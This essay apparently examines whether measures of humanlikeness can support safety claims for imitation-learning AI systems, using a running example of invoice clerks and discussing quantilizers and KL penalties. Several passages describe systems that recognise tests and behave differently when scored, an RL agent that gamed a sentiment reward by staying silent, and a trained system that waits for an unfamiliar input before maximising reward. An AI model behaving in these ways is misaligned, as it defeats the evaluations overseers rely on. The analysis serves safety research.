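Suppose clerks query 90% of large invoices and 10% of small ones, regardless of what the invoices are for. In the firm's records, 98% of invoices are either large ones for travel or small ones for supplies. Model A has learned to query large invoices, and model B has learned to query travel invoices. Each assigns 90% probability to the decision that follows from its rule.

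| | NLL on ordinary invoices | NLL on controversial invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, uses size | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Model B, uses subject | 0.360 | 2.083 |

On a large travel invoice, both models predict a query and the controversy score is 0.1. On a large invoice for supplies, A predicts a query and B predicts a payment, so the score is 0.9. A random sample of 100 invoices contains about two of these controversial cases, so B looks almost as good as A. A test made up only of such cases shows that A's predictions match the clerks' decisions and B's don't.

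Golan and colleagues used an optimizer to create controversial images for nine models that recognize handwritten digits. Thirty people then rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary ones. A model that learns what images of each digit look like predicted their ratings best overall. On the ordinary digits alone, it ranked below conventional classifiers, which learn only to tell the digits apart.

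The firm could use the method to check what optimization has changed by comparing the trained system with its starting version. It would collect invoices that the two versions handle differently and ask clerks to handle them. If the clerks' decisions mostly match the starting version's, training has moved the system's decisions away from the clerks', even if its score rose.

Controversial items can't reveal a mistake that all the candidates share. If clerks respond to the supplier but both models have learned to use size, the models will agree, and a search for items that divide them will find nothing. Using candidates with different designs and training data makes this less likely. Artificial items can also be too strange to be useful. When Golan and colleagues paired conventional classifiers with each other, people often couldn't see any digit in the images. That counted against both models,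 but a firm may not care how its system handles an invoice that no supplier would send.

### When the developer trains again

Once the developer has the controversial invoices and the clerks' answers, it can add them to the training data. Model B might then learn that size matters, which would be a real improvement, or it might memorize the 100 invoices. Testing it on new controversial invoices can show which happened. But the clerks have to answer each new set, and the system's remaining mistakes may eventually be ones that every other model in the comparison also makes.

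Keeping a test secret until use prevents the developer from memorizing it. Human exams have a similar problem when questions become known, which *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists as item exposure. For one finished system, a secret test gives an unbiased estimate of performance on items of that kind. But as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues, even a high score on a fixed test can't show how a system will perform when conditions change.

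Secret items also have to use new experimental designs. Peng and colleagues tested whether twins tend to stick with a preselected option, as people often do. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic published experiment but none in a newly designed one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment. Twins could also reproduce published results in a secret test that changed only the wording of a famous experiment.

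Repeated attempts weaken the protection further. If an unsuitable system has a 1% chance of passing by luck, a developer who submits 20 such systems has an 18% chance that at least one passes, even with new items each time. If the firm reuses the items and reports which ones the system got wrong, the developer can work out the answers. The firm should limit the number of attempts, report only the overall result and replace the items after use. It should also retest the system after any further training, because the old result applies only to the earlier version.

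Secrecy doesn't help if the system can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently then. Artificial controversial items are especially easy to recognize. To make tests harder to recognize, the firm can look for controversial cases among real incoming invoices and mix them into ordinary work.

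## What an imitation-based safety claim needs from a measure

If the firm's system pays some invoices wrongly, the firm can recover the money and retrain the system. But imitation-based safety claims are mostly about harm that nobody can undo, so the system has to be close enough to humans that acts which are very rare among humans stay rare in the system too.

### Three proposals

In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the AI company Conjecture proposes building systems that are "as safe as humans, for the same reasons". The systems would reproduce the steps of human thought in software, without simulating neurons and with nothing unexplained going on in the background. Conjecture expects them to stay within the range of human abilities and to fail in human ways. Its test is whether they could replace the people in any process without drastically changing how the process behaves.

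Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers, which are meant to do somewhat better than people while staying close to how people act. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a 0.1-quantilizer as an agent that ranks actions by expected usefulness and picks at random from the top 10% of a base distribution, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. Keeping only the top tenth makes each remaining action 10 times as likely. If the ranking overlooks some kind of harm, the expected harm of that kind is therefore at most 10 times what it would be under the base distribution.

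*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. At each step it takes the most plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose a clerk can either query an invoice or pay it, and one model puts the probability of a query at 90% while another puts it at 70%. The system then queries with a probability of 70%, pays with a probability of 10%, and leaves the decision to the clerk the other 20% of the time.

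In a toy test, this system stood in for a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients. It consulted her about 487 times on average, on roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter) makes the boldest claim. It argues that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction.

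### The argument

Leaving aside how each system works, the common argument is roughly this:

1. On a test, the system behaves much as humans do.
2. In use, it stays about as close to them.
3. Humans in the system's position rarely cause a disaster.
4. So the system will rarely cause one.

The conclusion doesn't follow from just any kind of closeness. Some distances that sound small leave room for frequent disasters.

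### How much harm a small distance allows

Suppose clerks commit a harmful act, such as wiring the firm's whole balance to a stranger, once in a million decisions. The table shows how often a system could commit the same act, given what we know about its distance from the clerks.

| What we know about the system | Highest possible rate of the act |
|---|---|
| TV is at most 0.01 | About 1 in 100 |
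| KL(P‖Q) is at most 0.01 nats | About 1 in 100 |
| KL(Q‖P) is at most 0.01 nats | About 1 in 600 |
| No act is more than 10 times as likely as among clerks | 1 in 100,000 |

For TV, the highest rate is the clerks' one in a million plus 0.01. For KL(Q‖P), let p be the clerks' rate and q the system's. Treating all other acts as one can only lower the divergence, so

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ 0.01

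With p at one in a million, the largest possible q is about 0.0016.

A 0.1-quantilizer based on the clerks satisfies the last row by design, even though its KL divergence from them is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, much higher than 0.01. That divergence alone would not rule out a system that commits the harmful act one time in five, because KL is an average and a system can concentrate its whole deviation on one act.

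To guarantee a rate of 1 in 100,000, TV would have to be below about 0.000009, or KL(Q‖P) below about 0.000014 nats. No general test of humanlikeness could establish that, because detecting a TV of 0.000009 would take about 76 billion test outputs, by the same formula that gives about 620 for a discriminator with 55% accuracy.

Counting harmful acts takes far less data. If 300,000 sampled decisions contain none, the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. But counting works only for harm that somebody has thought of and can recognize. Imitation is attractive because it could also cover acts nobody listed, provided people almost never commit them.

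A small TV is still useful when losses have a limit. If no mistake can cost more than $1,000, a TV of 0.01 adds at most $10 to the expected cost of a decision. If a mistake can cost $50 million, the same TV can add as much as $500,000. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda criticize earlier imitation-learning guarantees for assuming such a limit.

The quantilizer's guarantee has a condition too, which is that the effects missing from the ranking are all harmful. *When to use quantilization* points out that if those effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation still has a guarantee. For example, a few clerks may uncover frauds by phoning suppliers, but if the firm ranks decisions by speed, a quantilizer will never make those calls.

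### The blind spot of trial-level scores

Suppose a system follows the clerks' distribution 99% of the time and does something no clerk would do the other 1%. It gives each decision a clerk makes 99% of the probability that the clerks' distribution gives it, so its negative log-likelihood (NLL) is worse than the best possible score by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats.

For comparison, fine-tuning on human choices improved Centaur's NLL by 0.14. Nobody knows the best possible NLL for real decisions precisely enough to notice a gap of 0.01. The calculation uses only the decisions people made, so the result is the same whether the system produces harmless nonsense or empties the firm's bank account the other 1% of the time. KL(Q‖P) is infinite in both cases.

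Anyone who inspected the system's own decisions would soon find the problem, because a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one such act. A discriminator that pools many decisions could also find it, if it had learned to recognize such acts.

Inspecting samples has the opposite weakness, because it can't reveal that a system never pays a mismatched invoice. NLL does reveal this, because it becomes infinite at the first mismatched invoice that a clerk paid. The firm should therefore use both kinds of test.

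The NLL misses odd acts when they are scattered at random. If the system instead went wrong on every invoice from one country, it would give the clerks' real decisions on those invoices a probability of zero. The NLL would show this as long as the test included invoices from that country.

Training on human choices lowers KL(P‖Q), and *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) proves something close to the claim that enough of it also controls KL(Q‖P), for simple settings with a short list of possible actions. The bound on KL(Q‖P) in a given situation is roughly inversely proportional to the number of times the demonstrator has faced that situation. However, the proof mixes a small share of a default distribution into the imitator, and it requires the demonstrator to give some probability to every action in that default. If the default includes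 an act that no clerk would ever commit, the guarantee fails.

### Long tasks

All of these rates are for single decisions. A system that deviates at random on 1% of steps has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without deviating. KL divergence adds across steps, so 0.01 nats per step becomes 10 nats over 1,000 steps. Likelihood ratios multiply, so even if no act is more than 1.01 times as likely from the system as from a human, a sequence of 1,000 acts can be about 21,000 times as likely.

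Mistakes also lead to situations that people never got into, where the system has no examples to follow. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe a result by Ross and Bagnell (2010): an imitator that errs at a rate of ε in the situations its demonstrator encounters can make up to T²ε errors over a task of T steps, because one early mistake can spoil every later step. If the imitator can usually recover from mistakes, the limit is closer to Tε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the two limits are one error per task and one error per hundred tasks.

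Quantilizers have a similar problem, and MIRI notes that they behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose clerks pay a doubtful invoice from a new supplier 1% of the time, and the firm would fail only if it made six such payments in a row. If the clerks decide independently, the chance that they pay a given six in a row is one in a trillion. A 0.1-quantilizer that decides on each invoice separately could pay 10% of the time, which raises that chance to one in a million. The firm's failure would then be a million times as likely, although the expected number of bad payments would rise only tenfold.

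The firm could avoid this by applying the cap to whole tasks. It would rank complete months of clerks' work and pick one at random from the best tenth. But old decisions are of little use for next month's invoices, so in practice the firm would need a model that generates new months of work as clerks would.

In long runs without restarts, the imitator that asks for help is guaranteed to be very unlikely to cause an event if the person would be very unlikely to cause it. The guarantee assumes that the imitator considers a correct model of the person plausible. It is strong for a single decision, where an act is at most twice as likely as it would be if the person made every decision. This is because the imitator never gives an act more probability than the person would, and the person makes the decisions it hands over.

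Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's proven bound is much weaker over many decisions. Take 1,000 decisions with two options each, and suppose the system initially gives the correct model a weight of one half and uses a plausibility threshold of 0.01. The bound on an event's probability is then below 100% only if the person would cause the event less than about once in 10^21,000 runs, so nobody could use it to certify a system against one-in-a-million disasters. The real risk may still be tiny, and the researchers say they don't know whether a better bound is possible.

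They also acknowledge that it is often unrealistic to assume that one of the system's models is exactly right about a person.

### From the test to actual use

If 10% of the situations that come up in use never appear in the test, a system could do anything in those situations without changing its score on any measure.

A discriminator can help here if the firm trains it on the situations instead of the system's outputs. If it can tell test invoices from real ones with 55% accuracy, the TV between the two sets is at least 0.10, and the firm should make the test more realistic before it relies on any score. If the discriminator can't tell them apart, that is only weak evidence that the two sets are alike, because the system may use cues that the discriminator missed.

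A system that recognizes tests could exploit such differences by acting like a clerk only when it detects a test. One reply is that a pure imitator has no obvious reason to do this, because clerks don't know which of their invoices will end up in a data set, and training rewards the imitator only for predicting what they did. Cohen and Hutter defend imitation learners against six arguments that they are dangerous, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator.

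This reply is much weaker for a system trained with reinforcement learning to score high on humanlikeness. That training rewards the system for how it behaves while a judge or discriminator is scoring it. If the system can tell when it is being scored, the reward does not discourage it from behaving differently at other times. So optimizing for the measure also weakens the argument that the test result will carry over to use.

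The firm can also test real decisions by having a clerk review a random 1% of them before they take effect. The system can't recognize this test, because the firm picks the sample only after the system has decided. But on average, about 99 harmful acts would take effect before a clerk caught one. Random review therefore works well for finding common deviations but is unlikely to prevent a single disaster.

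### Humans in the system's position

It's hard even to establish that people are safe. To be 95% confident that clerks commit the harmful act less than once in a million decisions, the firm would need records of 3 million decisions with no harmful act. A clerk who handles 100 invoices a day would take about 120 years to make that many decisions.

People's behavior also depends on their position. The firm's clerks have supervisors, limited access to the bank account and a reason to fear the police. An AI system in their place may have none of these constraints. Arbital's *Against mimicry* discusses a "copycat" agent that does whatever its user would do. It makes the comparison precise by having the user operate the AI by remote control and send outputs in exactly the format the AI would use. The firm could collect its reference data this way by having clerks work through the system's own interface.

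But nobody can work by remote control at a thousand times human speed, so P is undefined for a system that runs that fast. Commenters on *Cognitive Emulation* raised this problem, noting that people could run many copies of such systems at high speed. At a rate of one harmful act per million invoices, a clerk who handles 25,000 invoices a year would commit one harmful act in 40 years, while a system that handles 25 million would commit 25 a year.

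Copies can also fail together. Suppose one clerk in 1,000 would steal if given the chance. A firm with 100 clerks has about a 10% chance of employing a thief, who would control 1% of its payments. If the firm replaces all its clerks with copies of a system that imitates one randomly chosen clerk, there is a 0.1% chance that the copies would steal, but they would control all the payments. The expected loss is the same, but the typical loss when there is a thief is about 100 times larger.

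Other commenters questioned whether people are safe. One wrote that "we have never made a safe human", and another pointed to the leaders of companies racing to build powerful AI.

Conjecture argues that we have long experience of what people can do and how they fail, and that our laws and institutions are built around abilities in that range. It doesn't claim that people are inherently aligned or that their thinking would survive extreme conditions. This argument is reasonable for systems that work at roughly human speed, in human numbers and under human supervision, but it gives much less support to running a million fast copies. Conjecture also concedes that its proposal wouldn't stop malicious or negligent users.

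### Claims about reasoning

Conjecture wants a system that plays chess well for the same reasons people do. Saying that a system does this is a claim about how it works. As in the dispute over Centaur, a match in behavior on any of the four measures doesn't establish that claim.

The system's reasons matter even to a firm that cares only about behavior, because the firm can test only a small part of what the system might face. If the system queries large invoices because it has worked out that large mistakes cost more, it will probably also be careful with large refunds. If it has only memorized which invoices clerks queried, nobody knows what it will do with refunds. So a claim about the system's reasoning, if true, would help justify using it in cases the firm hasn't tested.

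A developer might try to support an imitation-based safety claim by having the system write out its reasoning and scoring that text for humanlikeness. But the text could sound human while something else determines the decision. To check this, the developer could change one step of the written reasoning and see whether the decision changes as a person's would. If it does, the decision depends on the text, but the system may still not have arrived at the text in a human way.

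Conjecture hopes to avoid the problem by building systems out of parts that people understand. Its later page, also called *Cognitive Emulation*, describes training language models for specific tasks and using them sparingly as components. If this works, the evidence for safety would come from examining the parts, and the humanlikeness score would only be a check on the whole. One commenter asked whether building systems that are safe for human reasons requires understanding why humans are safe, which seems difficult. It seems to, because a designer who wants to keep the parts of human thinking that make people careful has to know which parts those are.

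### KL penalties toward an imitator

Most developers don't want a pure imitator. They train a language model further with reinforcement learning and rely on the usual KL penalty to keep it close to the original model, which imitates human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this penalty may not prevent acts that no human would commit.

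Part of the problem is that KL(system‖humans) can be infinite even when training makes KL(humans‖imitator) small and the penalty keeps KL(system‖imitator) small. For example, the system that follows clerks 99% of the time is only about 0.01 nats from the clerks by the measure used in training. If a developer uses it as the imitator, reinforcement learning can raise the share of inhuman acts from 1% to 100% for a penalty of only ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

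Even with a lot of data, the imitator's errors may still be common enough to matter. The paper's main theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the person and gives shorter programs more weight. Any good model of the firm's clerks can be extended with a rule that, after the first invoice in a new currency, the clerks will do whatever earns the most reward. Until such an invoice arrives, both models fit the records equally well. If the rule adds 20 bits to the program, the ideal imitator must give models with this rule a total weight of at least about one in a million.

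A system trained for reward can wait for the unfamiliar invoice and then follow the rule, with a total penalty of at most 20 bits (about 14 nats) for everything it does afterwards. More records help only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

They then tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student, played by Mixtral, and rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral's own predictions at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With the 20-nat cap, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned the agent half the maximum reward.

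Most of the agent's penalty came at the start, because once both sides had been silent for a while, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent was also silent, but less consistently. GPT-3.5 rated Mixtral's teaching without the extra training above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget didn't make silence less frequent, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

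A budget of 10 nats allows the agent to adopt a pattern that Mixtral would produce once in about 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so they think the agent moved further from people than from Mixtral. They didn't check this against Mixtral's training data, and web text contains many broken transcripts. The experiment doesn't confirm the theory's claim that high-reward strategies tend to be simple, but it does show that an agent can use a modest KL budget to switch to a simple, unhelpful pattern and stay there.

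Replacing KL divergence with total variation (TV) distance would weaken the safety claim. Even if the imitator were perfect, a TV limit of 0.01 would let the system move 1% of its probability to whichever act earns the most reward, including one that no human would commit. If KL(system‖humans) is finite, the system at least cannot take an act that has zero probability among humans.

A heavy penalty can also work like a quantilizer's cap. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the penalty leads to an exponential reweighting of the imitator's outputs. If the reward for a whole output is between 0 and 1, this reweighting can make no output more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the imitator, where β is the weight of the penalty. A β of 0.43 gives a cap of about 10. Because the cap is relative to the imitator, it doesn't reduce inhuman acts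 that are already common in the imitator's behavior. The cap also grows quickly if the system can collect rewards over a long period.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose penalizing divergence from the imitator that asks for help. That imitator's probabilities are never higher than the person's, as long as the correct model is among its plausible models, so a system that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to the person. Nobody knows how to build a practical version for large language models. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) have since published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, and there doesn't seem to be a published rebuttal. An obvious objection would be that real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, and the researchers list this as the main limitation of their negative results.

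### Which claims each measure could support

An average-case claim is that the system does about as well as people in ordinary use, where a single mistake has limited consequences. A worst-case claim is that acts people almost never commit are almost as rare in the system's behavior, including acts nobody thought to test for.

| Measure | Claim it could support | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Human or language-model judges | None | A tie may only mean that the judges missed the differences |
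| Trained discriminators | None, though they can refute a claim | High accuracy proves a distance, but low accuracy doesn't prove closeness |
| Divergences on general text features | None | Important decisions may barely affect the features |
| Divergences on the firm's own clusters | Average-case, for how often each decision occurs | The firm can estimate these frequencies directly |
| Trial-level scores | Average-case, for the situations tested | A small gap to the best possible NLL limits the TV |

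For trial-level scores, Pinsker's inequality limits TV to at most √(KL/2), so a gap of 0.01 nats guarantees an average TV of no more than about 0.07 per decision. The firm still needs a good estimate of the best possible NLL, and it has to score the system as it will actually run.

None of the four kinds of measure can support a worst-case claim alone. For harmful acts that the firm can list and recognize, it can sample the system's decisions and count how many are harmful. For all other acts, the guarantee has to come from how the firm produces the decisions. If ten clerks each propose a decision and a program picks one, no act becomes more than ten times as likely as it is for a single clerk, however the program chooses. If the firm replaces the clerks with ten runs of an imitator, a harmful act is at most ten times as likely as it is in a single run, but a good humanlikeness score can't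 show that the single-run rate is low.
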